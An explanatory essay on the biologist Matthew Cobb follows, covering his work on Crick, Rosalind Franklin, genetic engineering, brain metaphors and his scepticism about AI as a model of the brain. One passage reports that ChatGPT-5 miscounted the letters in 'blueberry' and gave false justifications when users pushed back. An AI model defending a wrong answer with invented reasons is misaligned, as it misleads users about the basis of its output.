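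In the 1950s Crick also proposed a brilliant but incorrect idea, a "comma-less" genetic code in which a cell could start reading anywhere and never mistake where a triplet of bases begins. The four bases can form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 triplets, far more than the 20 amino acids need. AAA cannot have a meaning in such a code, because in AAAAAA the cell could not tell where one triplet ends, and the same goes for the other three triplets of identical bases. The remaining 60 form 20 sets of three, such as ACG, CGA and GAC. Writing ACG twice gives ACGACG, which also contains CGA and GAC, so only one triplet in each set can have a meaning. That leaves exactly 20, one for each amino acid. The historian Angela Creager, in *Doing Someone Else's Crossword* (Los Angeles Review of Books), calls the idea "completely wrong but influential". The real code does use triplets, but several of them can specify the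 same amino acid.

### Changing genes

In *The Genetic Age* (2022), published in the United States as *As Gods: A Moral History of the Genetic Age*, Cobb describes how scientists learned to alter genes. Three uses of genetic engineering particularly worry him. The first is editing human embryos in ways that their descendants will inherit. The second is the gene drive, a method for changing or wiping out a wild species such as a mosquito. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so almost all the offspring inherit it and it can spread even if it does harm. The third is experiments that make viruses more dangerous to prepare for pandemics.

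Geneticists have paused their own experiments four times since the 1970s because the risks alarmed them. The best-known pause led to the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on safety rules. Cobb reported on the conference's fiftieth anniversary for the Los Angeles Review of Books. He thinks genetic engineering is too important for scientists to control alone, and wants society to have a say in how they use it.

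### Crick and Rosalind Franklin

Cobb's biography, *Crick: A Mind in Motion*, came out in November 2025. Robert Olby had published a full-length biography of Crick in 2009, so Cobb's is not quite the "first major biography" that its publisher advertises, but it covers more of Crick's life. Cobb worked through the two main collections of Crick's papers and many smaller ones. He portrays Crick as someone who rarely did experiments, preferring to gather other people's results, work out what was logically possible, and argue about it with a partner, usually a younger man. Crick also loved poetry. In 1959 he bought Michael McClure's *Peyote Poem*, about a drug he had never heard of, and pinned it up in his hall. He and McClure later became close friends and exchanged letters for decades.

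In the book, Cobb rejects the common belief that Watson and Crick stole the double helix from Rosalind Franklin. Franklin studied DNA at King's College London using X-ray diffraction, which involves passing X-rays through a sample and working out the arrangement of its atoms from the pattern they make. Science News' *What was Rosalind Franklin's true role* recounts the familiar story, in which her colleague Maurice Wilkins showed Watson an image called Photograph 51 and Watson instantly saw a double helix that Franklin had missed. The scene comes from Watson's 1968 memoir, which Cobb considers gripping but unreliable.

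Cobb and the historian Nathaniel Comfort, who is writing Watson's biography, published their evidence in 2023, including a neglected letter and an unpublished news article, both from 1953 (University of Manchester, *Rosalind Franklin’s contribution to the discovery of DNA structure highlighted*, 2023). In January 1953, Franklin had suggested that Crick talk to a colleague who had an informal report of the work at King's, and showed no sign of minding that he might learn her results. Cobb and Comfort call her "an equal member of a quartet who solved the double helix" in *What Rosalind Franklin truly contributed to the discovery of the structure of DNA* (2023).

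Cobb (2025) adds in *Crick and Watson Did Not Steal Franklin's Data* that if the photograph had been so decisive, Franklin, an expert, would surely have realised it herself. Watson and Crick spent about a month building models, partly by shuffling cardboard shapes of DNA's components. An American chemist who shared their office told them that the textbooks had some hydrogen atoms in the wrong places, and Watson used the corrected shapes to find how the bases pair. Franklin later became a close friend of Crick and his wife Odile, and twice stayed with them to recover after cancer surgery.

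Cobb goes further in that article and says that the breakthrough used none of Franklin's data. This is hard to accept, because Watson and Crick had seen a Medical Research Council report containing her measurements, including the symmetry of the DNA crystal. Creager explains that Crick, who had studied similar symmetry in proteins, recognised, as Franklin had not, that it meant the two strands run in opposite directions. In a paper published in 1954, he and Watson wrote that without the King's data their structure would have been "most unlikely, if not impossible", a passage that Cobb and Comfort themselves quote. In 1961 Crick said that the data that really helped had come mainly from Franklin. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the photograph was unimportant and that the final step, the pairing of the bases, came from model-building.

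Cobb has a stronger case on the separate question of whether Watson and Crick stole Franklin's data. According to Robinson in *Francis Crick*, Cobb argues in the biography that Franklin shared her data willingly, but that Watson and Crick should have asked her permission before using it in print. The friendship is weaker evidence than the letter, because Franklin may never have known how much they relied on her work. Watson's memoir appeared ten years after she died.

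The book won the 2025 Hatchards First Biography Prize, and Profile Books' *Crick* quotes dozens of admiring reviews. It was also one of five books shortlisted for the 2026 Elizabeth Longford Prize for Historical Biography. The chair of the judges, the historian Roy Foster, told Flyn (2026), in *The Best Historical Biographies of 2026*, that Cobb makes the science accessible without avoiding its difficulty.

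Kirkus Reviews (2025) agreed that Cobb is at his best on the science, but called the book "knowledgeable but bloated". Its reviewer complained that Cobb says the details of Crick's affairs are none of our business, but includes Crick's gastric reflux and wallpaper. By contrast, Pederson (2026), in *Crick A Mind in Motion*, ranks the book above the earlier biographies and credits Cobb with being the first to deal properly with Crick's views on eugenics and his treatment of women, including his sexual harassment of a student.

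Pederson is less sure about a 2003 letter that Cobb discovered, in which Crick describes Watson as slow to take in the evidence about DNA. Crick wrote it fifty years after the event, and Pederson suspects him of playing down Watson's part. Creager is "not convinced" by Cobb's argument that Crick helped to create modern neuroscience in the last third of his career, when he moved to California to study the brain. Cobb concedes that Crick made no decisive breakthrough there.

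## How he came to write about brains and computers

While writing *The Idea of the Brain* (2020), a history of attempts to explain how brains work, Cobb discovered how much Crick had influenced neuroscience. He told Kalb (2020), in *Q&A with Matthew Cobb*, that Crick "kept on barging into the chapters" on the period since 1950, and had a key role in all of them except the one on neurotransmitters.

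The book's main idea goes back much further. In 2002, just before he left Paris, Cobb published an article on Swammerdam's experiments on frogs in the 1660s. The experiments contradicted a theory of René Descartes. Descartes knew of statues in royal gardens that were moved by water pressure, and he thought nerves worked the same way. He wrote that when a foot gets too near a fire, the heat pulls a thread inside the nerve, which opens a pore in the brain. "Animal spirits", a kind of fluid, then flow down the nerve into the muscle, which pulls the foot away.

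If Descartes was right, a muscle could not contract without a connection to the brain, and it should swell as it contracted. Swammerdam cut a muscle from a frog's thigh with its nerve attached, irritated the nerve with scissors, and saw the muscle contract. He then sealed a muscle in a glass syringe with a drop of water in the tip, so that any change in volume would move the drop. The drop hardly moved, correctly, because muscles don't change volume when they contract. When he used a whole frog heart, the drop moved a lot, probably because the heart squeezed air trapped inside it. Swammerdam trusted the heart result and explained away the correct one, though neither fitted Descartes's theory.

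He could not say what does travel along a nerve, but compared it to the vibration that runs down a plank when someone taps one end. This was closer to the truth than a fluid, but it suggested no experiments and nobody took it up. Cobb concluded from the episode that scientists explain nature using the most advanced technology of their day, which in 2002 meant computers. He expected that explanations based on computers would one day seem quaint too.

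By December 2015 Cobb was writing a book about the brain. He told Marchant that he had been reading about Galen, the Greek physician who used live pigs to show an audience that the brain controls movement. The New Statesman (2020) recounts that an animal went on squealing when Galen squeezed its heart but stopped when he squeezed its brain. Even so, it took another 1,500 years to settle whether the heart or the brain controlled the body.

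Cobb had been saying for years that scientists take their metaphors from technology, but he did not at first plan to build the book around this idea. He told Kalb that he had intended a fairly simple chronological account and turned to machine metaphors when he was struggling to find a unifying theme. Scientists have compared brains to computers since about 1950, so he treated everything after that date as "the present" and, unusually for him, organised those chapters by theme.

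The book came out in March 2020 and reached the shortlist for the Baillie Gifford Prize, Britain's most prestigious award for non-fiction. Literary Hub's *Here’s the shortlist for the 2020 Baillie Gifford Prize for Nonfiction* (2020) lists it alongside books on the Beatles and the Haitian revolutionary Toussaint Louverture.

### From fountains to computers

The motto of *The Idea of the Brain* comes from Steno, the anatomist whom the Royal Society credited with the discovery of eggs. In 1665 Steno argued that the brain is a machine and that we should study it as we would any other machine. Christie (2020) quotes his advice "to dismantle it piece by piece" and see what the pieces can do separately and together. Researchers have followed it ever since, but they have had different machines in mind. Cobb sets out the consequences in an essay that shares several sentences with the book and was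 published by the German testing company TÜV SÜD. Each kind of machine led researchers to new experiments and new ways of reading old ones, but also limited what they could think.

In the podcast episode *Why has the brain always been our hardest puzzle?*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025) asked Cobb to describe the hydraulic statues that Descartes used to explain a reflex as a purely physical process. Researchers could test this explanation, and they soon cut a frog's nerve and found that no liquid spurted out. The model also hid the difference between nerves that carry sensations and nerves that move muscles, because Descartes had the same nerve doing both.

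By the early nineteenth century, experiments on dead animals had convinced people that nerves use electricity. The telegraph, which carried messages to a centre and instructions back out, suggested what that electricity might be doing. People also used the comparison in reverse, and in the 1840s they described London as the brain of the country, receiving information from the provinces. Alfred Smee, an inventor who worked for the Bank of England, made brass devices that he claimed could represent ideas. Cobb has tried to follow Smee's criss-crossing diagrams and thinks he was "basically bonkers", but the diagrams excite computational neuroscientists today because they look like early versions of a large language model, an artificial neural network trained on huge amounts of text.

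Telegraph wires are fixed, whereas a brain can respond to the same signal in different ways. The telephone exchange, from the 1880s, was a better model because an operator could connect any caller to any other. But an exchange does not process what the callers say. In the early twentieth century Edgar Adrian, the first person to record spikes from a single neuron, hung weights from a frog's muscle and found that a heavier weight produced more spikes, all of the same size. He described spikes as a code that carries information. The computer was then an example of a machine that takes in coded information and processes it.

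Cobb believes that the computer metaphor, which describes the brain as a machine that takes in, processes and stores information, has served neuroscience well but may be reaching its limits. It leads people to think of the brain as passively responding to inputs and to forget that it is an active organ in a body, with an evolutionary history that shaped how it works. In the TÜV SÜD essay, he writes that the brain is not a computer, but "is more like a computer than it is like a clock". He also writes that even the simplest brain is not a computer "like anything we have built", which leaves open whether it might be a computer of some other kind.

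Cobb's reasons for thinking the computer metaphor is wearing out are suggestive but not conclusive. Laboratories produce enormous amounts of data and nobody is sure what to do with it, which reminds him of the 1870s, when the telegraph metaphor was fading and many researchers decided that consciousness might be beyond explanation. According to Science News' *‘The Idea of the Brain’ explores the evolution of neuroscience*, he also takes the existence of objections to the computer metaphor as a sign that it is ending, but people object to good theories too. The older metaphors also did not all fail completely, since nerves do carry electrical signals.

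Reviewers mostly admired the book. Christie, a historian of science, agreed with a cover quotation calling it a masterpiece. American Scientist's *Making Sense of the Brain* (2020) praised Cobb's handling of the history, but counted 551 names in the index, which left less than a page per person. Its one serious complaint was that he avoids the mathematics and mentions ideas such as Bayesian statistics without explaining them properly. This is surprising, because his own group had used a Bayesian decoder to identify odours from a maggot's neural spikes.

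The last paragraph lists about a dozen ways scientists might eventually understand the brain, or find there is no overall theory to discover. O'Mara, in *The Idea of the Brain*, compares its ending to the blank screen at the end of *The Sopranos*, because the final sentence consists only of the word "Or" and a dash. Cobb explained on the American biologist Jerry Coyne's blog that a newspaper sub-editor cut that word from an extract, and that he had to complain to get it restored in the online version.

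### Neurons as logic devices

A theory of the brain influenced the design of the computer, but not that of the earlier machines. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed that each neuron is a logic device, either on or off. Suppose a neuron receives signals from two others, A and B. If it needs two signals, it fires only when A and B both fire. If it needs only one, it fires when A or B does. If B's signal prevents firing, it fires when A does and B does not. These are the basic operations of logic, and a network of such neurons can combine them to work out whether a more complicated statement is true.

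In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann was planning one of the first modern computers. In the account Cobb gave Eagleman, von Neumann told the US government that he would build a computer like the brain, and that he knew how because McCulloch and Pitts had worked out the brain's wiring. Computers still use his basic design. Descartes had borrowed his model of the brain from garden fountains, but neuroscientists who adopted the computer as their model were partly getting back an idea from their own field, since people had first compared the computer to the brain.

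The idea was wrong about neurons. Cobb thinks it was brilliant, but in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (April 2025) he called it "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. His example is a neuron that detects when a maggot's body has stretched. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, and it fires more the more the body stretches, so its signal indicates an amount rather than a simple yes or no. The 1943 model leaves out such graded signals. It also leaves out the different chemicals neurons use to communicate, some of which spread widely and change how whole circuits behave for seconds or minutes.

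### Is the brain a computer at all?

This doesn't settle the larger question, because "computer" can mean more than a machine of von Neumann's type. The reviewer in American Scientist argues that the brain is literally a computer, just as the heart is literally a pump, even though it has no silicon and doesn't use binary arithmetic. In this broad sense, a computer is anything that uses information systematically to produce a result, whatever it is made of.

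The stretch neuron is consistent with the broad view. Analogue computers represent quantities with something that varies continuously, such as a voltage, and the units in modern artificial neural networks can also take intermediate values. Quanta Magazine reports that a network needs between five and eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. This shows that each artificial unit is much simpler than a neuron, but also that enough of them together can do what a neuron does.

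Cobb's second example is the lobster's stomach. About 30 neurons make it grind food in two rhythms, and the neuroscientist Eve Marder has studied them for decades. She knows which genes are active in them and which chemicals affect them. But according to Cobb, she still can't explain why they produce those two rhythms and not others that the models allow, or predict what will happen if she changes the activity of one neuron. He told Kalb that if we don't understand the lobster's stomach, it is hard to see how we can progress with more complex brains.

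The example shows how little neuroscientists understand, but the circuit could still be computing. Eagleman pointed out, and Cobb accepted, that nobody can fully explain how large language models produce their answers either, even though people built them out of simple units and they certainly run on computers.

His other example was the computer he was using for the interview. If he took out the microphone, the podcast would be over, because no other part would rewire itself to replace it. Brains are more flexible. Cobb described a woman who was born without much of the left side of her brain, which usually handles language, but who spoke normally. Eagleman added that surgeons can remove half of a young child's brain to treat epilepsy, and the other half takes over its work.

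The brain does differ from an ordinary laptop in this way, but the microphone is a poor example because it does the job of an ear, and a person who loses both ears doesn't start hearing through the eyes. Some artificial systems can also work around damage, as the internet does when it sends data by another route after a link fails. Eagleman agrees that the brain is unlike standard hardware running software, because the signals that pass through it change its wiring, but his point is about what kind of computer the brain might be.

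Cobb's complaint about passivity has a similar weakness. One of Coyne's readers asked why a computer should be passive. Cobb himself admires the wartime work of the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested that the brain builds a model of the outside world and uses it to predict the effects of its own actions. A computer program can also build such a model and use it in this way.

Cobb's examples therefore count against the idea that the brain is a fixed, digital machine, but do little to challenge the broader idea. The broader idea may not explain much, though. The lobster's neurons compute in this broader sense, but knowing that doesn't help Marder explain their rhythms. In *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?*, a December 2026 podcast from The Transmitter, two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether brains compute and, if so, how.

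### A map of the maggot's brain

Cobb prefers to start with small brains. In 2020 he hoped that detailed work on maggots, worms and flies would let theorists test their models, since some theorists were working "in a vacuum". According to American Scientist, he also predicted that it would take 50 years to understand a maggot's brain.

In 2023 researchers published a wiring diagram of the whole larval brain. The diagram shows which neurons connect to which, so it reveals the routes a signal could take and rules out any theory that depends on a connection that doesn't exist. It doesn't show which routes the animal uses at a given moment, or how chemicals alter the circuit's behaviour. Work on other animals suggests that these gaps matter. Marder knows a great deal about the circuit in the lobster's stomach and still can't predict what it will do. Blanchard (2026) points out in *The Idea of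 the Brain* that the nematode worm's nervous system is still not fully understood, though it has only 302 neurons.

When Eagleman said that the maggot's wiring diagram had not provided the answer, Cobb replied that the field lacks ideas. He wants ideas about concrete problems like this one before anyone attempts a theory of consciousness.

### Crick's objection to neural networks

Cobb's doubts about AI as a guide to the brain owe a lot to Crick. In the mid-1980s Crick got to know researchers around San Diego, including Geoffrey Hinton, who were developing artificial neural networks. These programs, the predecessors of today's language models, are made of simple linked units and learn by adjusting the strengths of the links. One small network learned the past tenses of English verbs and made the same mistakes as a child, producing "goed" even after its trainers had given it "went".

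Crick was impressed, but insisted that anyone offering such a program as a model of the brain had to make it biologically realistic. He objected above all to back-propagation, the method the networks used to learn. Suppose a network with just two links in a row multiplies an input of 1 by 2 and then by 3, giving 6 when the right answer is 5. Back-propagation calculates how much to weaken each link.

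| Change | New output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First link from 2 to 1.9 | 1 × 1.9 × 3 = 5.7 | falls by 0.3 |
| Second link from 3 to 2.9 | 1 × 2 × 2.9 = 5.8 | falls by 0.2 |

Changing the first link has a bigger effect because the second link triples the change. The correction to the first link therefore depends on the strength of the second. Back-propagation starts with the error at the output and works backwards, using the strength of each link to calculate how much to adjust the ones before it, even in a network with millions of links.

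Crick argued that nothing in the brain sends a correction back through the same connections in this way. Cobb acknowledges that researchers have proposed ways around the problem but thinks Crick was clearly right.

But the objection is about how a network learns, and two systems that learn differently can end up doing similar things. Quanta Magazine reports that Ev Fedorenko's team at MIT found that artificial networks and the human brain can process sentences similarly. Jenelle Feather, another researcher, says that current AI models are much more like parts of a real brain than any earlier models were. In December 2025, Neuroscience News reported that brain recordings from people listening to speech showed a sequence of steps closely matching the way language models transform text.

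These similarities make it harder to dismiss the networks as models of the brain. But they are similarities between patterns of activity, which different mechanisms could produce. Researchers also have trouble seeing how either system works, and the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes comparing the two as "the myopic leading the myopic".

### What Cobb says about AI

Cobb made his most sweeping remark about AI in the April 2025 interview, where he said of neural networks, "They do not understand anything." A maggot, he said, "knows things about the outside world in a way that no computer does". Each maggot learns from its own surroundings and so becomes different from other maggots, but people only know how to give a machine knowledge by feeding it facts.

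In the conversation with Eagleman, released on 25 August 2025, Cobb was amazed by what language models can do but unwilling to call them intelligent. ChatGPT-5 had just come out, and people were finding that it kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's and gave false justifications when they argued. Eagleman replied that the models are intelligent in a different way from us, failing at some easy things and doing others that we are no good at. They could instantly write a Shakespearean sonnet about Pokémon meeting Godzilla on Mars, which neither man would have expected a few years earlier. Cobb answered that any machine lets people do things they can't do themselves, just as a computer draws a straighter line than a hand does.

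The blueberry example has dated quickly. AI systems proved famous mathematical conjectures in 2026, so a mistake in counting letters is weak evidence of the limits of what they can do. The comparison with drawing a line also looks weaker, because finding a proof requires a long chain of reasoning that nobody has laid out in advance. The claim "They do not understand anything" is no longer believable for mathematics if understanding means grasping how ideas fit together well enough to produce new results. But a proof is not evidence either way if understanding means the kind of knowledge a maggot gets from living in the world. The proofs also do not affect what Cobb says about how brains are wired or how they learn.

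He was more open to persuasion about the future of neuroscience. Eagleman predicted that young scientists who grow up with language models will think about the brain in terms of them, and that researchers will use AI to find patterns in data that people would miss. Cobb wanted "a bit more meat" on the first idea, but said that Eagleman might well be right. He suggested that Marder should give her lobster data to an AI, and that the models might solve such problems without our ever learning what the ideas were. He had finished his book in 2019 feeling that the field was stagnating, and conceded that this might now be changing. In the TÜV SÜD essay he had allowed that AI might give the computer metaphor "a new lease of life", though he doubted it.

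He has been more definite about consciousness, telling Kalb in 2020 that conscious machines were centuries away, as was an explanation of how consciousness emerges from the brain. He did not call such machines impossible, and the last paragraph of his book lists computers "becoming conscious" among the things that might one day provide an alarming new insight. Mitchell (2026), in *Could AI become conscious?*, also leaves the possibility open. He thinks today's systems are not conscious, but that arguments ruling out consciousness in all future ones are a stretch. Neither view gives much support to a timescale as precise as centuries.

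Cobb does not appear to have made any public statement about AI in 2026 or taken a position on its risks or regulation, although he has written a book about the dangers of genetic engineering.
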